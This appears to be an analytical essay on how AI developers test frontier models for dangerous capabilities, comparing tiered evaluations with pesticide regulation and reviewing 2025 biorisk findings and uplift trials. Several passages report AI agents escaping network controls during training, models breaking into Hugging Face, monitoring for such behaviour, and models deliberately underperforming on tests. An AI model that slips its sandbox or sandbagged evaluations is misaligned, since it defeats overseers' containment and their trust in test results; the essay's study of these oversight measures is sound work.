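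In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently unlikely to have crossed a capability threshold. If it couldn't, the policy required it to act as though the model had. Anthropic had thus decided in advance that uncertainty would count against the model, whereas OpenAI's three options leave open whether it would.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which is built around roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic assesses a model's capabilities and safeguards together. This can give a fuller account of the danger than a capability test alone, but it weakens the direct link between a test result and a required response. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause development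 whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The company sets an alert threshold below each level, so that its tests should give warning while there is still time to prepare. In the first version, published in 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

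In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached that level, but that a revised version might do so within months. It sped up its work on safeguards and released the model. An alert like this is less disruptive than a rule that blocks release, and a false alarm mostly means that the company prepares earlier than it needed to. The alert's usefulness depends on how far below the real danger it is set, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can estimate that distance well.

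### Lighter tests for models behind the frontier

Developers that build weaker models have less reason to pay for the most demanding tests. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) allows for this. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to run light evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable points during development and a full assessment before release.

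Developers can test a model less extensively if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they already have good grounds to consider acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on inexpensive benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and those benchmarks must reliably predict the results of the fuller tests. The developer must also have no reason to expect that another difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, would increase the risk.

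This resembles a pesticide screen, except that the limit is another product's score. The comparison is sound only if the reference model is acceptable and the two models face similar conditions of use. Suppose a new model scores 40% on a test of hacking skills and the reference model scores 60%. If the reference model is available only as a monitored online service, while anyone can download the new one and remove its safeguards, the new model could be more dangerous despite its lower score.

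The Code also requires developers to include safety margins when they define their limits. A margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, for safeguards that work less well than expected, and for the possibility that evaluators failed to draw out the model's full ability. The Code does not prescribe a number, so two developers can leave very different margins for the same kind of danger.

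METR (2025) has published a template that companies can adapt into their own safety framework. It is based mainly on the Code and partly on California's frontier AI law, and contains example wording and blank sections for the developer to complete. METR does not believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, or that it is what METR would recommend if there were no regulations to satisfy. A small developer that adopts it would save a good deal of drafting, but would still have to find tests that can distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one.

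Larger developers also use evidence other than test scores. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists research by others, experience with released models and investigations of serious incidents as sources for risk assessments. An incident can reveal a danger that no evaluator thought to test for, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

### Reviews before internal use

A policy that focuses on public release can miss dangers that arise before it. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, and the main one was a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

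OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before internal deployment and again before external deployment. A model begins in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in isolated environments. It may then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment.

These moves increase exposure even if the model's capability stays the same. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model in internal use can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its employees' messages. Isolation offers less protection than it did in research, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. Before allowing internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and whether monitors can understand what it is doing. Some of these tests replay records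 of real programming work. Outside organisations also test the most capable models before public release.

OpenAI wants written safety arguments before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It models these on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, in which an operator sets out structured evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

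OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests the reviews can delay a model. An incident on 20 September shows why controls during research matter too. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training got through a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

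### How these procedures compare with pesticide tiers

AI developers have adopted much of the structure of a tiered pesticide assessment. They start with inexpensive tests, treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, and save expert studies for models that seem to need them. They also restrict use when they cannot show that unrestricted use is safe. OpenAI's decision to reserve Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities for approved users resembles the EPA's restricted-use rule for some pesticides.

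But refined testing of an AI model can itself be dangerous, whereas a toxicologist can expect an insecticide to stay in its laboratory tank. To measure the full strength of a cyber model, evaluators may have to remove its safeguards and give it tools, and the July incident began in an evaluation of that kind. A developer may therefore need to strengthen its security before it can safely check whether a flag was a false alarm.

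The companies also have no equivalent of the EPA. OpenAI designs the tests, interprets the results and makes the release decision itself. Outsiders have begun to examine more of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will study its models and safeguards from inside the company.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will receive access to some of OpenAI's source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on what each evaluation requires. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that this is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask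 it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. Such independent reports could expose a bad release decision, but OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to release a model.

Pesticide regulators also work with published numerical limits, such as the EPA's levels of concern, while OpenAI's framework contains no figures for its indicative thresholds. The EPA's levels do not depend on how toxic competing products are, but OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

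OpenAI has proposed something closer to a fixed limit for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed an agreed level of capability. It would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures general ability, so developers could use it to decide when to test for hacking or biological skills, but not as a substitute for those tests. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

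When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Its Preparedness Framework has no rule as definite for a model that may have crossed a capability threshold.

Without such a rule, a developer could keep commissioning deep dives until one cleared its model. Suppose each deep dive has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the developer can run up to three independent deep dives and release the model as soon as one clears it, the chance of a wrong clearance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. OpenAI's later tests of Astra confirmed the flag, so the problem did not arise in that case. In future cases, developers could reduce the risk by publishing the design of each deep dive, and the result that would clear the model, before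 the deep dive begins.

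## How closer study changed the biological-risk findings of 2025

Closer study confirmed OpenAI's first warning about Astra's hacking skills, but it did not confirm the biological warnings of 2025. That year, three developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. As researchers moved from written questions to real laboratory work, AI appeared to help novices less, but the results were too imprecise to show that the models were safe.

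### Four models flagged without proof

| Model | Date in 2025 | What the developer concluded about biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May | It could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July | It had no definitive evidence of High capability, but treated the model as High |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 1 August | The model had reached the alert threshold, and only further study could show whether it had reached the critical level |
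| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August | It had no definitive evidence of High capability, but treated the model as High |

The developers all had roughly the same concern. Anthropic's threshold, for example, was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons capable of mass harm. Outside experts found that Opus 4 gave better answers than earlier models on some weapons-related topics but still performed poorly on other essential ones. Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it wanted to practise running them before they became necessary. It decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model it tested at the same time, did not need them.

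ChatGPT agent can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explained that the company's previous models had already been close to the High threshold and that the new one was slightly better. Each recent improvement looked minor, but OpenAI thought a series of them could take a model over the threshold. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards, even though the company could not be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

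Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model gave some help at certain stages of some routes to harm, but that this help had gaps. The company added safeguards while it continued to investigate.

OpenAI said it applied the High capability label to GPT-5 mainly so that it would be ready for later, more capable versions, and described the model itself as still "on the cusp" of that level. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, found it about as capable as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not treated as High. Anyone who read the new label as a measurement would therefore have overestimated how much GPT-5 had advanced.

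### What the written tests found

The easiest evidence to gather came from written questions. The best-known set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which tests the ability to work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong and what to do about it. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions in the full test, 172 require an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a more recent AI model.

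In the harder version of the test, the model must judge several statements and gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. If a question had five statements, random guessing would succeed 1 time in 32. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's models, o3 scored 42.0% and GPT-5 41.4%.

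SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. It scored 37.7%, lower than the ordinary version, so an evaluator who wants a cautious estimate should test both and use the higher score.

Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They considered the VCT much more informative than other public tests. The VCT asks about practical knowledge that is hard to find online. One of the other tests asks the model to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

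By 2025 the VCT had largely stopped working as a screen, because it could no longer clear any new model. Anthropic had set its limit at the experts' average, and even Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of the Claude 4 models, exceeded it. OpenAI had earlier used an easier version of the test, on which the human average was 40%, and even its older GPT-4o beat that. If a test flags every new model, developers can't use it to decide which ones need closer study. Anthropic therefore called the VCT "saturated". Ho and Berg did not, because models were still far from a perfect score, and the test could still be used to compare them.

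Other written tests gave less alarming results:

- OpenAI rewrote 108 questions about laboratory procedures so that models had to compose an answer instead of choosing one. Every model scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs, which was 42%.
- Anthropic compared Opus 4 with experts on 33 questions about biological weapons. The model did better on 17, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its limit, and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic warned that the grading was unreliable.

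These models did better than most virologists on the VCT but worse than a typical scientist with a PhD on the rewritten questions. If a developer had used only one of these tests, its choice of test would have affected its rating more than the differences between the latest models.

### Longer tasks and expert reviews

Anthropic also gave its models longer virology assignments, which required them to plan a piece of work and design several parts of it. A score below 50% would count as evidence that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold, a score above 80% would count as evidence that it had crossed it, and anything in between would call for more study. Opus 4 scored 83% on one assignment and 72% on the other, so the first result was evidence that it had crossed the threshold and the second was inconclusive. The model was allowed several attempts at each assignment, so a novice would still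 have to recognise a good one.

Expert reviews helped with that question, because a reviewer can judge whether a mistake would matter in practice. OpenAI asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. Its answers to knowledge questions were close to an expert's. The reviewers thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's errors could cause even a semi-experienced person to lose months of work and thousands of dollars.

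Deloitte's biosecurity staff reached a similar view of Opus 4. They thought the model substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a biological weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. These reviews are more realistic than a quiz, but they are still experts' predictions of what novices would do.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic ran a small controlled trial to observe novices directly. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a list of essential steps.

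The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift, the improvement due to the model, by dividing each model group's score by the internet-only group's score. Uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

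The size of the trial supports that caution. The averages for the internet-only and Opus 4 groups each have a published margin of 13 percentage points. If those margins describe how much individual scores varied, and each group had nine members, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 3.6. The ratio also depends heavily on how well the internet-only group did. Opus 4's ratio would have been 3.15, which is above the limit, if that group had scored 20%, and 2.1 if it had scored 30%.

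Ho and Berg objected that Anthropic had not explained where its limits came from or published the grading scheme. They also pointed out that five times the internet-only score would be 125%, which makes no sense if the highest possible score is 100%. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem. This presumably means 80 percentage points, so the assisted group would have needed 105%. If scores were capped at 100%, no model could have reached either limit in this trial, however dangerous it was.

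That problem does not affect the 2.8 limit, the one that mattered for Opus 4, because it corresponds to a score of 70%. But without the grading scheme, outsiders cannot tell whether a plan that scores 70% is nearly workable or still missing something essential. Anthropic might reasonably keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained everything it left out. The range of possible scores, for instance, would not help an attacker.

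They still thought the ASL-3 safeguards were largely justified, because the tests made it plausible that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. They did not consider the tests strong evidence of this, but they thought no better evidence existed yet.

Few other developers had run even this kind of trial. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier text-based trial for Meta's Llama 3. Testing people on written plans also leaves out the hands-on skill that laboratory work demands. Anthropic acknowledged that such a trial was a much weaker substitute for reality, but applied a similar limit to it to be conservative. In effect, it assumed that help with writing a plan would become equal help with carrying it out.

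### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with little or no experience of laboratory biology. Over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

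The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the software that normally blocks dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start, and GPT-5 from 7 August, when less than a third of the sessions remained. All participants received four hours of training in using AI models but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

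The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce.

The results for single tasks were a little more favourable to AI. The group with models succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Even that difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, unless the researchers counted only people who attended at least 35 sessions.

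Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values and the probability of each. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of succeeding at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made novices somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful, but the most likely effect was a modest improvement. The researchers put the probability of any improvement at about 85%. They planned this analysis only after seeing the low success rates, so it is less reliable than a test they had committed to beforehand.

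### Why novices gained less than the test scores suggested

Experts write the VCT questions, so the model gets the details that matter in the right technical terms. A novice whose cells are dying may not know what to describe, and may not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when they asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

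Images may also explain some of the gap. More than half of the VCT's questions include an image, so the test measures what a model can do when someone shows it the problem, but 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded one. This is probably not the whole explanation, since participants who uploaded more images, or used the models more in general, were no more successful at growing cells.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells properly may teach more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

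Experts also overestimated how much AI would help. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI would complete the core tasks. The researchers had planned for higher rates, 18.8% and 40.4%. In both cases, the expected success rate more than doubled with AI. Much of the evidence behind the 2025 flags was expert judgement about what novices could do with a model's help. This error is a reason to treat such judgements with some care, although it comes from a single trial.

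### Why the trial does not clear the models

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect that might matter. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, rising to 73% if AI had tripled the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

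People with AI also seem to have gotten further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them, a larger share of the group with AI succeeded. Eight weeks may have been too short for this advantage to lead to more completed tasks. Someone intent on causing harm could take longer and would have a stronger motive to keep trying. They could also work at home and ask other people for help, both of which the trial prohibited.

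Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be in reality. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock that included the materials they needed. The researchers simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into a single project. These features could have raised both groups' success rates, so it is hard to know whether they made AI's contribution look larger or smaller. An attacker who had to find equipment and suppliers might get useful help from a model, or might fail for reasons no model could fix.

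Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. They measured what ordinary novices achieved after brief training, whereas a worst-case estimate concerns what the most capable and determined users could achieve. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory experience, the group OpenAI's reviewers expected to benefit most. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, but the company also prepared safeguards against models that help experts.

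Even a precise result might not have settled how to classify the models. The top of the interval, 2.62, is slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic would have accepted in its planning trial, but Anthropic compared average grades for a plan, while Hong and colleagues compared chances of succeeding at a task. No developer has said how much a novice's chance of success must increase for the help to count as "meaningful", and Hong and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on an amount. A factor of 1.4 would reassure someone who thinks the danger to society begins at a tenfold increase, but someone who starts from the number of deaths in a pandemic might consider even a 40% increase in a small probability unacceptable.

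The trial did change the balance of evidence. Students using the models of mid-2025 clearly did not work like specialists, even though a model had scored almost twice as high as specialist virologists on a test. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio, which developed the test, agrees that such trials would be the strongest evidence of biological risk from AI, but argues that written tests still have an important place below them. Written tests are cheap enough to run on every model, while two-month laboratory trials are not.

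### Results that arrive after the next model

The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues' paper is dated almost six months later, 18 February 2026. By then Google DeepMind had released Gemini 3 Pro, and in the company's list of model cards, the card for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is dated 19 February. The best available evidence about novices in a laboratory was therefore about models that developers had already replaced.

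Pesticide regulators rarely face this difficulty, because a chemical does not change while they study it. For AI, reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones, because newer models are generally more capable. If the trial had shown that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal, that would have been a strong reason to worry about their successors. A finding that they helped only a little is much weaker evidence about those successors.

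By late 2026, the written tests were not much help in measuring how much had changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for a SecureBio test about human pathogens, on which a score of 31% exceeds that of the median expert. Beam scored highest, but the five leading models were within one percentage point of each other, too close to show which would be most useful to a novice.

Developers can shorten the delay by using results before publication. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) drew on preliminary findings from a randomised laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum co-funded it. It resembles the one that Hong and colleagues published three months after the report, which the Forum also helped to fund, but the two documents name different laboratories. Google DeepMind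 acknowledged that the findings concerned an earlier model but still thought they usefully indicated how AI advice translates into physical work.

Ho and Berg suggested running such trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every new model. Developers could then check whether success in the laboratory rises with scores on written tests, which a single trial cannot show because it provides only one point of comparison. If it does, the cheaper written tests could serve as a rough guide between trials.

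### Whether developers lower a finding

At least one developer has withdrawn a biological warning after further study, which is how a tiered assessment should work. In August 2025 Google DeepMind could not tell whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In November it said later analysis had "confirmed" that the model had not.

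However, the public can do little to check the correction, because Google DeepMind did not describe the analysis behind it and also changed the definition of the critical level between the two announcements. The August definition described a model that could significantly assist someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. The November definition describes a model whose help to people with low to medium resources would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company regards the newer approach as better calibrated to real-world harm.

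That may well be an improvement, since it requires assessors to consider risk and not only what a model knows. But when a developer revises its estimate and its limit at about the same time, outsiders cannot tell which revision caused the new result. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on the VCT, yet under the new framework it did not even reach the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached under the old one.

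Google DeepMind based its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro on different evidence. The model's answers were mostly accurate, but they contained little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail a novice would need. Outside testers found that the model could save time for people with technical training, but was of minimal use to those with less training and sometimes hindered them. This finding agrees with what OpenAI's reviewers had predicted for ChatGPT agent and is compatible with the laboratory trial.

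Even so, the company kept its biological safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it found Opus 4 was below the threshold. In a later account of that decision, it still described the protections as precautionary. A developer has little reason to dismantle safeguards it has already built when it expects its next model to need them.

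Keeping the safeguards does inconvenience biologists and other legitimate users. OpenAI designed the monitoring software for ChatGPT agent to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, and accepted that it would sometimes block safe ones. In a deliberately difficult test, about 35% of the material the software classified as dangerous was actually safe. OpenAI planned to offer vetted researchers a less restricted version, which would reduce the inconvenience without requiring the company to prove that its original warning was a false alarm.

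## When a conservative result justifies holding back a model

Four models prompted biological warnings in 2025, and their developers released all four after adding safeguards. Holding a model back has greater downsides than adding safeguards, so it needs a stronger justification.

A gate is a rule that forbids a developer from releasing a model, or training it further, until a stated condition is met. In a primer on such rules, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay until certain protections are in place. The primer presents this as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever appear, since the doubters expect the commitments to require little more than testing. But if a screen that errs towards false alarms can trigger the gate, the doubters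 will also have to accept delays.

The case for letting a screen trigger the gate has four premises:

1. The screen rarely misses a dangerous model.
2. Releasing a dangerous model costs far more than delaying a safe one.
3. Better evidence will arrive soon.
4. The developer can match its response to the evidence and reverse it later.

### Two tests in a row

Suppose developers build 100 models, 5 of them dangerous. A screen catches 95% of the dangerous models and clears 70% of the safe ones. A second, more expensive test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models, and its errors are independent of the screen's. These numbers are invented. The table includes fractions of a model because it shows averages over many such groups of 100.

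| | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the screen | 0.25 | 66.5 | 0.4% |
| Flagged by the screen | 4.75 | 28.5 | 14% |
| Flagged, then cleared by the second test | 0.48 | 25.65 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by both tests | 4.28 | 2.85 | 60% |

The screen flags about 33 models, six out of seven of which are safe. The second test clears 26 of them, which greatly helps their developers. However, 1.8% of the models it clears are dangerous, about five times the rate among models that passed the screen. The rate is higher because the second test, though fairly accurate, starts with a group that contains nearly all the dangerous models.

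Adding the second test to the screen removes most of the false alarms but raises the share of dangerous models missed from 5% to 14.5%. A developer can avoid most of this increase by using a second test that also errs toward flagging models as dangerous. If it caught 98% of dangerous models and cleared 80% of safe ones, only 0.4% of the models it cleared would be dangerous, the same as for models that passed the screen. The developer would then hold back about six safe models instead of three.

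All this assumes that the two tests make independent errors. If a model deliberately underperforms on both, or if both tests leave out the same route to an attack, the second result adds much less evidence than its 90% accuracy suggests.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. If it is dangerous, releasing it now leads to an expected harm *H*, which allows for the chance that nobody misuses it. Holding it back leads to a smaller expected harm *h*, which is above zero because someone might steal the model or a rival might release a similar one. Waiting also deprives society of benefits worth *D*.

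Releasing the model therefore has an expected cost of *qH*, and holding it back has an expected cost of *D* + *qh*. Holding back is better when

*q*(*H* − *h*) > *D*.

The developer should hold the model back when the probability of danger, *q*, times the loss avoided, *L* = *H* − *h*, exceeds the loss from delay, *D*. This means *q* must be greater than *D*/*L*.

Suppose the delay lasts six months and we measure every loss in months of the model's benefits, so *D* is 6. The right decision for the models in the example then depends on *L*.

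| Loss avoided if the model is dangerous | Break-even probability | Models worth holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | Only those flagged by both tests |
| 50 | 12% | Flagged models, unless the second test clears them |
| 500 | 1.2% | All flagged models, even if the second test clears them |
| 5,000 | 0.12% | Every model, including those that passed the screen |

Whether to release a flagged model also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 1 in 100 were dangerous, a flagged model would have a 3% chance of being dangerous, and at a loss of 50 the developer should release it. If 20 in 100 were dangerous, the chance would be 44%. People who agree about a test's accuracy can therefore reach different decisions about a flagged model because they have different estimates of how common dangerous models are.

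*q* and *L* should both be best estimates. If a developer uses worst-case figures for both, the overstatements multiply. Cautious inputs have distorted priorities in chemical regulation in this way. The extra weight that people give to avoiding a disaster should be included in *L*, where everyone can see it.

### How often the screen misses

Nobody knows how often tests for dangerous capabilities fail to detect them, and OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment responds that most current tests are easier than the real task, and that developers can leave a buffer below the dangerous capability.

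The objection is a stronger reason to distrust models that pass than to release models that fail. If the screen in the example caught only half of the dangerous models, 8% of flagged models and 3.6% of passing models would be dangerous. A flag would still be a reason for concern, though a weaker one, and a pass would no longer be very reassuring.

### What a mistaken delay costs

Delays do the most obvious damage in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same skills as attackers. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux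 kernel, the core of the operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown.

OpenAI's own researchers found the Firefox flaws, and the company also reported 304 critical Linux findings to the software's maintainers, with proposed patches. If OpenAI had left such a model unused, attackers might have found some of those flaws first. A developer can therefore provide some of a model's benefits to defenders without releasing it to anyone, and those benefits don't belong in *D*. The developer's lost revenue doesn't belong there either, except where it reflects something of value that the public went without.

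Others doubt that a mistaken release would do so much harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that people can use only through a developer's online service. Small-scale misuse would probably happen first, and the developer could notice it and withdraw the model.

This argument is reasonable for many cyberattacks, which are frequent and vary in size. It is weaker for biology, where the first successful misuse could start an epidemic. OpenAI tracks a capability under its framework only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and withdrawing the model afterwards would do little about such harm.

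Some regulators also treat one large disaster as worse than many small accidents that kill the same number of people in total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, which limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000, and of one that kills 100 people to 1 in 10 million. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths rises tenfold. A developer that took the same view would use a larger *L* than the expected number of deaths implies.

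### Whether better evidence arrives in time

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the evidence arrives before the decision has to be made. OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding about Astra. But the results of the laboratory trial with novices came out almost six months after the work ended and still didn't settle the main question.

The value of a second test depends on how long it takes. In the example, suppose that the loss avoided is 50 and that adequate safeguards take six months to build. For each flagged model:

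- releasing it at once has an expected cost of 7.1;
- holding it until the safeguards are ready costs 6;
- testing it for one month, and then holding it for the other five only if it fails again, costs 2.8.

The last figure includes the harm from dangerous models that the second test clears. If the test took more than about five months, the developer would do better to skip it and wait for the safeguards.

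Developers can shorten the wait by running slow experiments with people before a model exists. The Carnegie Endowment describes experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a chat service. The transcripts show where novices get stuck and what advice helps them. Evaluators can then turn these exchanges into automatic tests and run them on each new model.

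### Restricted access and added safeguards

A developer can respond to a flag without withholding the model from everyone. It can add safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, and still release the model to the public, or it can restrict the model to vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. It can also withhold the model from everyone for a time.

Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 50. A ban would prevent all of that loss but cause a loss of 6 itself. Restricted access would cause a loss of 2 and leave 10% of the original loss, and added safeguards would cause a loss of 0.5 and leave 40%. The response with the lowest expected total loss depends on the probability that the model is dangerous.

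| Probability that the model is dangerous | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | Ordinary release |
| 1.7% to 10% | Public release with added safeguards |
| 10% to 80% | Restricted access |
| Above 80% | Temporary ban |

With these numbers, a model flagged once or twice should go to vetted users only. But if a second test clears a flagged model, the developer should still add safeguards. A ban is worthwhile only when the danger is almost certain or when restricted access would not work, for example because criminals could easily take over a vetted customer's account.

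These responses are also less reversible than they look. A developer can lift a ban, though it can't recall published weights, but as the biological cases showed, developers seldom remove protections once they have built them. Safeguards also add ongoing computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. The best remedy is to set an end date for the restriction in advance and extend it only if the developer finds a reason to.

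### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

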